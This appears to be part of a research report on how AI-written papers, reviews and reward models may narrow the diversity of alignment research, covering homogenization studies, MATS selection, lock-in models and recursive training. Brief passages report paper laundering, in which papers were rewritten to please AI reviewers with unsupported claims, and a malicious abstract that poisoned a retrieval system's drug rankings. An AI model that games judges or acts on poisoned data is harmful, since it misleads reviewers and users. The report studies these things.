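AI suggestions can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned 293 people to write a very short story with no AI help, with access to one story idea from GPT-4, or with access to up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included the chance of finding a publisher, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity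 test gained the most.

However, the stories in both AI groups were more similar to one another than the unaided stories were. The increase was about a tenth of the full range of similarity that Doshi and Hauser found among the unaided stories. They compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off using the AI's ideas but the group explores less. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that product ideas a model produced by itself were also better on average than people's ideas but less varied.

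The loss of variety depends partly on who does the planning. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. They measured how similar each story was to the rest of its group, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The unaided stories averaged 0.647. Students who planned the story themselves and left the drafting to ChatGPT averaged 0.710, and those who worked with it throughout averaged 0.743. Students who could only approve or reject what ChatGPT proposed averaged 0.779, and raters found that the quality of their stories had also changed for the worse relative to the group that worked with it throughout. Students were randomly assigned to the three AI groups, but everyone wrote without AI first, so the comparison with unaided stories is less secure. ChatGPT 3.5 is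 also several generations old.

If research works like story writing, newcomers who bring their own questions and have an agent run the experiments should lose less variety than those who pick questions from the agent's list. The evidence on research ideas is more limited. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) includes a pilot in which a model generated research directions for 24 AI researchers and gave four of them ideas it had also given to someone else. Sending people directions meant for others was not a good remedy, because those directions had about the same potential for growth but were harder for the recipients to understand and carry out. An assistant that steered newcomers toward unfamiliar schools might have the same problem.

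Newcomers also ask AI for feedback, and models may rate work differently than people do. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan et al., 2026) collected 70 machine-learning proposals from 35 student teams, some of which worked with AI. Human reviewers rated the AI-assisted proposals almost the same as the others, only 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, while GPT-4.1 rated them 0.18 points higher. This is weak evidence of a bias toward AI-assisted work, because the difference between the human and model results was not statistically significant. Also, for 19 of the 20 research questions, either all the teams used AI or none did, so the model's higher ratings may reflect the questions rather than the use of AI.

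The evidence is clearer that some models review generously. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of conference papers. Such phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model, and 44 of 192 by people. Praise for everyone would give a student less reason to doubt the direction an assistant had suggested, though it would not favor any school.

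### The routes into alignment research

A newcomer's choice of projects depends on who is willing to supervise them. MATS, the fellowship program that supplied some of the proposals in Ye and Benton's experiment, is a major route into the field. It had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort. Applicants who passed the early rounds applied to particular mentors, who each ranked their own candidates, so the topics on offer were those the mentors wanted to supervise.

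MATS already uses AI to help select applicants. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and models scored the rest against rubrics. On the empirical track, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.60 if the person's experience was distant from the research they had applied to do. An applicant with 80 out of 100 on everything would drop to 64. This penalty makes sense for a twelve-week program that wants people to start quickly, but it makes moving between schools harder. It doesn't affect a theorist who applies to work on theory.

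The model also advised on how well each applicant suited each mentor. Mentors made their own rankings but could see the advice first, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* If a ranking agrees with the advice, the model may have predicted the mentor's taste or influenced it, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

Many fellows go on to work at the organizations that supply the mentors. MATS reports that more than 200 alumni work at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and it recruits mentors from all five. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has been both a MATS fellow and a mentor. Of the 123 alumni who answered a survey in 2025, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference.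 The survey was voluntary and probably overrepresents successful alumni. Its questions were about jobs and papers, and the published results don't cover whether anyone's views changed.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, also funds much of the field, including MATS. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

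Critics think this closeness affects which research gets done. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, have written that academics took up mechanistic interpretability partly because students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses an ethnography of the field that found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk of monoculture. All of this arose without AI-written papers, so if the loop starts, it will start in a field where a few people's preferences already have a lot of influence.

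The usual defense of this closeness is that it saves time. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said taking someone he knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have a real reason to accept that trade-off.

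MATS has also tried to correct imbalances. After its winter 2023–24 program, it said it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance", and a year later it considered whether prospective mentors would add to its research diversity. MATS has since dropped the word "theory" from its full name, now Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, but its 2026 program still had a theory track.

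Bringing in outsiders as raters is hard. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. They did not compare schools of alignment, but their result suggests that few people know both fields, even though the two are neighbors. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that few outside AI safety knew basic terms such as scalable oversight (the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). A developer who recruited such people as raters would first have to teach them the field, and if they learned it from a research agent, they would no longer be independent of the loop.

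### How authors become raters

Machine-learning conferences make authors serve as reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), for example, requires qualified submitting authors to review other papers, as *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains. If AI agents helped one school of thought submit twice as many papers with twice as many listed authors, that school would also supply about twice as many reviewers, even if nobody had changed their mind.

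Reviewers also use AI. At the 2026 conference, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to a policy that banned language models, and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer. Compliance was imperfect, but the policies did change behavior. In a survey afterward, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model, compared with 22.5% under the ban.

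This is good evidence that limited AI help doesn't change a conference's decisions much on average, but it tells us less about whether that help favors one school of thought. If the models had made reviewers kinder to benchmark studies and harsher on theory, the two effects could have canceled out. The experiment also covered only one round of reviewing, while the loop depends on what reviewers have absorbed over years. And models can change what reviewers write. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an earlier randomized experiment at another conference, in which a model commented on more than 20,000 reviews and 27% of the reviewers who got comments revised their text.

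Researchers' ratings are also less stable than the training methods assume. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated ideas and one human idea. The researchers rated the same human idea again, typically about three weeks later, along with a new selection from the AI. Their second score for the human idea was 0.44 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, though a change of that size could be chance. Individual scores changed much more, but the relative importance they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable.

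Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune how the AI selected ideas. The new selection seemed better, but the gain disappeared once they corrected for the change in the human idea's score. That score may have changed because seeing AI-generated ideas altered the researchers' standard of comparison, and the study's design couldn't rule this out. If so, a developer who surveyed raters before and after they used its agent could mistake a shift in their standards for better research.

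### When everyone learns from the same model

The experiments so far cover only how AI influences people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies what happens when the AI also learns from the people it influences. It defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and focuses on false beliefs in a whole population.

Their formal model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new measurement, which is correct on average but noisy, and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result. Each person then combines the broadcast with their own measurements. More confident sources get more weight.

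The problem is double counting. Suppose the true number is 10 and a person's first measurement is 12. The AI includes her 12 in its estimate and sends her the estimate, which she treats as independent confirmation. She becomes more confident and reports her increased confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the fraction of a person's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and λ₂ the fraction of the AI's stated confidence that a person accepts. Confidence that goes from the people to the AI and back is multiplied by

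(*N* − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

If this product is below 1, recycled confidence fades and new measurements eventually correct any early error. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to their number, so early errors outweigh later measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then settles on the true value with probability zero.

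With 100 people, the product reaches 1 when both fractions are 0.1. When both are 0.2, the product is 4, so recycled confidence quadruples on every round trip. Large groups can avoid this growth because people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a large crowd. Fact-checking would also help, as would knowledge that the AI gets from sources other than its users.

In alignment research, λ₁ would correspond to how strongly ratings shape the agent, and λ₂ to how far researchers trust what it writes. A rater who helped train an agent and later takes its papers as support for her view would be counting her own opinion twice. But the model has no schools of thought and no initial majority. Everyone in it also gets a steady supply of unbiased measurements, which conceptual alignment research mostly lacks. With weaker evidence, a real field might take longer to correct an error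 even below the threshold.

The researchers then simulated the process in ordinary language. They used 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play people with opinions on a contested topic from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert authority, which read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. In one case, two opposing camps became a single extreme camp after 200 rounds.

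The simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how likely it is among people. The copies followed instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence that could have changed their views. Since they were all the same model, they may also have shared a tendency to drift in a particular direction.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and several versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts drawn from it at random tended to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

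Over the year, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the researchers' main measure, the trend in diversity bent sharply downward all three times the site switched to a newer version, although other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

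Most outside influences change gradually, so a sharp change in the trend on the day a new model version replaced the old one suggests that the switch contributed to it. But this doesn't show a feedback loop, in which the model learns users' earlier opinions and repeats them back. The new version differed from the old one in many ways, and people may have asked about a narrower range of things because it was better at some tasks or answered in a different style. People who mention fewer concepts also don't necessarily hold fewer beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and recommend randomized experiments. They also suggest that science could develop such an echo chamber if both authors and reviewers rely on language models, but they did not test this.

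### Forces in the other direction

Researchers can become known by attacking a dominant view. The larger a school is, the more people will read a paper showing that its main method doesn't work. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders got attention because so many other researchers were using the technique. Critics have likewise compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, where researchers saw what they hoped to see.

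This incentive works best where a critic can win the argument with evidence, such as an experiment showing that an interpretability method fails. It works less well for the claim that a field has neglected agent foundations, which no experiment can show. Even successful criticism may not help the smaller schools, since researchers who abandon one empirical method will often move to another.

AI can also make an unfamiliar school easier to learn. A student who has heard of agent foundations but knows little logic can ask an assistant to explain one of its theorems in terms she knows and work through an example. Reviewers already get similar help. In the ICML survey, 66.5% reported using a model to understand the paper they were reviewing. If this help let other raters follow a proof, a shortage of theorists on a panel would matter less. Qiu and colleagues suggest a related explanation for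 the rising diversity among GPT-3.5 users. These users may have been learning to use the model for more things.

Smaller schools are also doing their own recruiting. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to choose from a list of open problems and points them to a collection of results with machine-checked proofs. A newcomer could enter this way without first adopting the assumptions of the large empirical teams, and a proof checker would accept her result regardless of her school. She would still need an income, however, and the organizations the paper recommends for mentoring and grants include MATS and Coefficient Giving.

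## How AI-written papers and reviews train the next reward models

A research agent's output reaches the next reward model through training data as well as through people. Developers train new models on published papers and reviews, and most reviews come with a score. A developer with too few expert raters could train a reward model on those scores, or train a model to write reviews and use it as a rater. But models now write many reviews, so the new reward model would partly learn to reproduce the scores that older models gave.

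Researchers call this recursive training. Most experiments on it have used ordinary text or images, but a recent one used peer reviews.

### Why rare outputs disappear first

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose information about the original data, starting with its rare parts. Eventually the outputs vary little and hardly resemble the original data. The researchers call this model collapse.

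The main cause is ordinary sampling error, which *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates with a die. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times and no 2 comes up. If you then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Losing a face this way is common, since ten rolls miss at least one of the six about 73% of the time.

An outcome with probability *q* is missing from a sample of *M* items with probability (1 − *q*)^*M*. If a school writes 1% of all papers and a model learns from 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that those 100 will include none of the school's work. Larger schools' shares also fluctuate, but they rarely hit zero. If each generation learns only from the one before, a school that reaches zero can't come back. Shumailov and colleagues show that a single outcome eventually takes over, and that each outcome's chance of doing so equals its original share.

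Unlike training on a majority's preferences, sampling error does not favor the leading school in any one round, so each school's share stays the same on average. Over many rounds it still reduces diversity, much faster in small panels of raters than in large collections of papers. With 1,000 papers per round, ten rounds would lower the chance that two random papers come from different schools by only about 1%. With a panel of ten raters, each drawn at random in proportion to the schools' shares of the previous panel, ten rounds would lower the same chance for two raters by about 65%.

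Shumailov and colleagues name two further causes that don't go away with more data. A model may be too simple to represent its training data, and the training procedure may fit the model badly. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models wrote more and more text to which the first model gave a high probability, but as errors built up, they also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced.

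### What keeping the old data protects

Keeping some old data in the training set can prevent most of this. In the Wikipedia experiment, performance fell only slightly when each new round included a random 10% of the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the old data. They argued that most earlier work had assumed new data replace old data, whereas in practice both probably accumulate.

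In one experiment, researchers trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of stories to train the next. The error on real test stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones.

They also proved why this works for a simple case, a series of linear models that each learn from data the previous one generated. Noise in the data adds some error in every round. If new data replace old, each round adds the same amount, so after ten rounds the error is ten times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the training set and adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first round. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error. When Gerstgrasser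 and colleagues discarded the old data but generated a larger synthetic set each time, the error still grew without limit, though more slowly.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) describes accumulation as the assumption researchers generally consider more realistic. It is clearly realistic for published papers, because old papers stay available. But a developer might discard old ratings because they apply to the output of outdated agents. A reward model trained only on the newest panel's votes would be in the replacement condition.

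A low average error can also hide the loss of rare features. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with pictures of faces. Later models still varied major features such as gender, but even with accumulated data they no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

Keeping every old paper doesn't preserve a school's share either. Suppose 1,000 alignment papers are published each year for ten years. Agent foundations accounts for 100 of them in the first year, before research agents arrive, and 10 in each of the nine years after. A collection that keeps everything would then hold 190 of the school's papers among 10,000. A model could still learn what such papers look like, but their share would have fallen from 10% to 1.9%.

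Three further results suggest that keeping old data offers only limited protection. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) analyzes a pipeline that first selects which signals to use and then fits a model to them. In that pipeline, keeping old data helps only if the selection step also keeps the signals that matter. Filtering training text for quality is a similar step. If the filter gives low scores to proofs without experiments, keeping those proofs in the archive won't help.

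*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers several models that learn from one another. In one example, a model gets much of its data from a natural source and the rest from a group of models that train on each other's output. The natural data would usually be enough to protect a single model from collapse, but it may not protect this one. Research agents from different companies could form such a group if they learned from one another's papers.

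The last result shows that typical members of a rare category can dwindle even while many items still get its label. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of fresh real pictures of clothing and slightly distorted pictures from the previous generator. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had moved other items into the loosely defined category and made typical bags less typical. By analogy, the number of papers labeled "agent foundations" could hold steady while the work its founders would recognize became rare.

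### Reviewers trained on synthetic reviews

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested recursive training on peer review. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on official reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). These reviews dated from 2018 to 2023, mostly before reviewers began to use ChatGPT widely. The trained model then wrote synthetic reviews of papers from the 2024 conference.

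Ho and colleagues trained four successors, each starting from this first reviewer. One learned only from official 2024 reviews. For the others, synthetic reviews made up 33%, 66% or 100% of the training set. The number of reviews and the training settings were the same for all four. The successors then reviewed 2,000 papers held out of every training set.

The researchers converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the embeddings were. They compared three reviews of the same paper by the same model, and also compared reviews of different papers.

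| Synthetic share of training reviews | Papers rated 6 | Entropy of ratings | Distance between reviews of one paper | Spread of reviews across papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.4% | 2.31 | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 43.3% | 2.14 | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | about 40% | below 2.31 | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 2.18 | 0.142 | 0.579 |

The successors' ratings became less varied as soon as synthetic reviews were added. Their entropy was equivalent to about 5.0 equally common ratings with no synthetic reviews, a low of about 4.4 when 33% of the reviews were synthetic, and about 4.5 at 100%. Low scores declined most, with the share of 3s falling from 20.1% to 8.9% at 33% and 11.2% at 100%.

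This made the successors worse at recognizing papers that official reviewers had disliked. When the official rating was 3, the successor trained only on official reviews gave a 5 or 6 54.7% of the time, and the one trained only on synthetic reviews did so 68.5% of the time. A rater built from such a model would be worse at telling weak work from average work.

The wording of the reviews changed more gradually. The distance between reviews of the same paper fell by about 11% overall, in roughly equal steps. Ho and colleagues describe the reviews as about 11% more similar, but similarity on their scale rose only from 0.841 to 0.858. Variety across papers fell by about 5%, and most of that drop had also occurred by 33%. In one example, the successor trained on official reviews wrote that a paper on video generation lacked a comparison with a particular competing method. The one trained on synthetic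 reviews wrote several times that the results were "not convincing enough".

Ho and colleagues then ran a second round from two of the successors, one trained on no synthetic reviews and one trained on 33% synthetic reviews. Each wrote its own synthetic reviews, which the researchers again mixed with official ones in different proportions to train new models. When the new training set contained only official reviews, both successors led to models with about equally varied reviews. When it included synthetic reviews, the models that came from the 33% successor wrote less varied reviews than those that came from the other. Their reviews of the same paper were closer together by 3.0%, 5.1% and 7.9% at synthetic shares of 33%, 66% and 100%.

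That result offers some hope that a round of training on human judgments can undo the damage. It also suggests that the damage compounds if training on synthetic reviews continues. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the narrowing would level off.

The researchers also tried to repair the most affected successor without retraining it, using a technique called activation steering. For 500 papers, they ran both the official review and the model's own review through the model and recorded its internal activity. They averaged the differences in activity to get a direction from the model's reviews toward the official ones, then added a small multiple of that direction to the model's last layer while it wrote new reviews.

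Steering restored about 44% of the lost agreement with official recommendations, 19% of the lost variety across papers and 13% of the lost entropy in ratings. However, reviews of the same paper became even more alike (the distance between them fell from 0.142 to 0.132), possibly because the researchers added the same direction every time, which moved all the reviews the same way. They also used steering in TrustReviewer, a practical system they trained only on official reviews. There, steering raised agreement from 73.85% to 75.40% and again made reviews of the same paper slightly more alike.

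These effects are small compared with the gap between official reviews and those of general-purpose models. Official ratings had an entropy of 2.38, compared with 1.53 for Llama without any training on reviews and 1.94 for Qwen3.6, a larger Chinese model. In this comparison, using a general-purpose model to review papers reduces variety more than a round of recursive training does.

Less variety isn't necessarily worse. Ho and colleagues say their measures don't capture review quality and that embeddings may reflect style more than substance. Some of the lost variety may have been noise, because human reviewers often disagree by chance. The experiment covered only one model family and one conference. Ho and colleagues didn't sort papers or reviews by school, so the results don't show whether any school lost ground, or whether proofs lost more than benchmark studies.

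### How much reviewing AI already does

The share of synthetic reviews at real conferences is already within the range that Ho and colleagues tested. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used an AI detector's labels for all 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. The detector classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), found signs of AI use in more than half.

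Kim and colleagues used a detector to estimate the share of ICML 2026 reviews that people had written without AI. It was 37.0% under the policy that allowed limited use and 52.2% under the ban, which implies far more AI use under the ban than reviewers admitted in the survey. Some reviewers may have hidden their use, but detectors also often mistake human reviews that a model has polished for reviews that a model wrote. The true rate of AI use under the ban is therefore uncertain, though far from zero. Among reviewers allowed limited use, 36.5% reported using a model in a way the rules specifically prohibited, such as asking it to judge the paper.

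Conferences have begun to produce AI reviews themselves. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one clearly labeled AI review, with no score or recommendation, to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In a survey, participants preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria but thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and contain technical errors.

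Authors also get AI feedback before any reviewer sees their work. ICLR (2026) offered people submitting to its next conference comments from a Google tool, and reviewers can't see those comments. At ICML, where authors had used the tool earlier, 31% of survey respondents who had experimental results said its comments had led them to run new experiments. Those experiments may well have improved their papers, but they also mean that a model's comments affected what researchers did, even though the model had no role in accepting or rejecting papers.

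In Ho and colleagues' experiment, one small model wrote everything. Reviewers use several models, write their own prompts and edit the results, which may preserve more variety. But official reviews from 2026 no longer record only human opinion, so a developer who wants human judgments to offset synthetic ones can't just add recent reviews to the training set.

### Papers rewritten for an AI reviewer

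Authors who expect an AI reviewer can adapt their papers to it. Baumann and colleagues tested an extreme case, which they call paper laundering. They had AI systems review 60 randomly chosen papers from ICLR 2026. They then gave each paper and its review to another model, which rewrote the paper with no human oversight and no new experiments.

The researchers tried four different instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. On average, the rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, and rewriting one cost about 25 cents. Most changes were stylistic, such as adding hedging words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". The substantive changes were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support.

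The rewritten papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues found that the average similarity between different papers' abstracts and introductions rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. They warn of an "intellectual monoculture" if the practice spreads.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The papers kept the same topics, methods and results, so only their presentation converged. The rewriting models came from a single family, so their writing habits could explain much of the convergence, whatever the reviewer preferred. Presentation still matters for the loop because AI judges and newcomers often learn from abstracts. The citation-trained judge, for example, received only titles and abstracts. If a rewriting model routinely described a theorem about shutdown as a contribution to measuring compliance, the next judge would have fewer examples of how theorists explain why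 their problems matter.

### Better reviews from fewer points of view

AI reviews can still be very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with human reviews from a Harvard service in which well-paid experts from other institutions comment on faculty members' drafts. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they had received as high or very high quality.

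The comparison covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once under the same guidelines as the human experts and without tools, and once with a specially designed prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews with their authorship hidden, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no made-up sources and contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

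To guard against a judge that prefers AI prose, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked claims against the manuscripts. The editors' verdicts provide another safeguard. Earlier studies had been less favorable to AI reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, for example, AI reviews covered more of the concerns human reviewers raised than a single human review did, but this advantage mostly disappeared after adjusting for length.

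The model wrote only one review of each paper per condition, so we can't tell from the experiment whether AI reviews would be as varied as human ones. King and Worthington say they did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviewing, or whether authors' revisions improved the papers.

Baumann and colleagues compared the variety of AI and human reviews, with somewhat older models. Across different papers, the fully AI-generated reviews from ICLR 2026 were about 4% more similar to one another than the rest were to one another. In a more controlled test, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, against 0.811 for human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers. Different AI reviewers' scores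 had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

Choosing the best individual reviews could still produce a worse set. Suppose each human reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a paper, independently of the others, and an AI reviewer has a 60% chance. The AI's review is then the best single choice. But the chance that at least one of three people notices the flaw is 78% (1 − 0.6³), while three AI reviewers that always notice the same things still have a combined chance of 60%. Two people and one AI reviewer do better than either group, at 86%.

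Real AI reviewers fall somewhere between identical and independent, and a large enough advantage in quality can make up for less variety. A single AI reviewer with an 80% chance of noticing the flaw would do better than the three people. But if the 20% of flaws it missed were mostly of one kind, such as assumptions that only a theorist would think to question, more AI reviews would not help catch them.

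This problem gets worse when reviews become training data. If one human reviewer is too harsh on theory and another too generous, a reward model trained on both will average out much of the difference, but when every AI reviewer makes the same mistake, the model learns it as part of what good research is. So King and Worthington's result is a strong reason for an author to want an AI review, but a much weaker reason for a developer to train future raters on AI reviews alone.

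### Reuse without a complete trace

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, looked for evidence of such feedback across scientific publishing. They drew on 230 papers and institutional records, mostly from a search that ended in July 2026. They found that AI-assisted writing is common in the scientific record and that complete AI-written papers are now available. One public project produced 166 of them on 67 AI topics. Reviewers gave 140 of these papers an average score of 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and only 11.4% reached an average of 6. An effective quality filter would exclude most of them from training data, at least until the agents writing them improve.

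Wang and colleagues also documented how later systems reuse papers and reviews. Dolma, the text collection used to train the open language model OLMo, includes 38.8 million scholarly documents. OpenScholar, an AI research assistant, searches 45 million open-access papers to answer questions. OpenReviewer, a model that writes reviews, was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews.

Past judgments already influence new research in some systems. SPARK trained an evaluator on 600,000 reviews and used it to filter more than 10,000 generated research ideas. ReviewGuard trained an evaluator on papers, reviews, decisions and later citations. Wang and colleagues consider the citation-trained judge and its idea model an even more direct path from past papers to new research.

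Small additions to the record can also matter. In an experiment with a biomedical database, adding a single malicious abstract substantially changed which drugs the system ranked as relevant to a disease. That abstract was designed to mislead, however, while ordinary papers from a popular school would influence a system because there are many of them.

No one has traced a particular AI-written or AI-assisted paper or review through every step of this feedback. Such a trace would have to show that the item entered a known training or search collection, that it materially changed a named successor system, and that this change altered a later paper, review or publication decision. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the feedback as partly established. They recommend that developers and archives keep dated records of what each collection contained, so that researchers can attempt a full trace.

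Ho and colleagues' experiment comes close to one under laboratory conditions. They know which synthetic reviews each successor was trained on and can measure how its ratings changed. But the successors reviewed papers from past conferences, so their ratings had no effect on which papers were accepted.

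## When the loop locks in and when it corrects itself

At *b* = 2/3, one round of training on a 60/40 panel raised the majority school's share of the output only from 60% to 64.8%. How much that matters depends on what happens when the output helps shape the next panel. To explore this, we can repeat the calculation, using each round's output shares as the next round's rater shares. The results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the amplification exponent for alignment researchers or how closely a new panel would resemble the research it learned from.

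### Repeating the round

As before, schools A and B do equally good work, and every model starts by writing half its proposals in each style. Each round raises A's odds to the power *a*, the amplification exponent, which here equals 1/*b*. If A begins with 60% of the raters, its share changes as follows.

| Round | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
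| 1 | 55.1% | 60% | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 60% | 71.3% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 60% | 79.7% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 60% | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 60% | 95.6% | over 99.9% |

If the exponent is below 1, the lead fades. At 1 it stays the same, and above 1 it grows until B almost disappears. Above 1, even a small lead grows, though slowly at first. At an exponent of 1.5, a school that starts with 51% needs six rounds to pass 60% but only five more to pass 95%. Qiu and colleagues' condition for lock-in also has a threshold of 1, though it concerns recycled confidence.

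The table assumes that every new model starts evenly balanced between the schools, but a developer is more likely to start from a model that has already learned from the last one's output. In the general formula, the output odds are the starting odds times the rater odds to the power 1/*b*. If the starting model and the raters both mirror the last round's output, the exponent becomes 1 + 1/*b*. That is above 1 however strong the penalty is, because the penalty holds the new model close to a starting point that has already moved toward A. At *b* = 1 the exponent is 2, as in the last column of the table. At *b* = 5 it is 1.2, and A needs eleven rounds to go from 60% to more than 95%. Old papers would remain in the training data, so a real starting model would probably lag behind the latest output, and the exponent would fall between 1/*b* and 1 + 1/*b*.

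The exponent is lower when raters are less partisan. Suppose members of both schools prefer their own side's work only 80% of the time. Near an even split, this multiplies the exponent by 0.6. An exponent of 1.5 becomes 0.9, and the lead shrinks. An exponent of 2 becomes 1.2, and the lead grows, but only until A's share reaches about 87%, because even a panel made up entirely of A's members would give B a fifth of the votes. B then remains a permanent minority, whatever the quality of its work.

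Panels also change gradually. If a developer replaced only a fifth of the raters each round, the first round would move the panel from 60% to about 61%. The slower change gives people more time to notice the trend but doesn't reverse it.

### What an outside check has to achieve

An outside check is a source of evidence about research quality that does not depend on the raters inside the loop, such as an experiment that skeptics can rerun. Suppose such evidence favors B, the smaller school, and divides A's odds by a factor *c* in every round. A's lead shrinks only if

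*c* > (A's current odds)^(*a* − 1).

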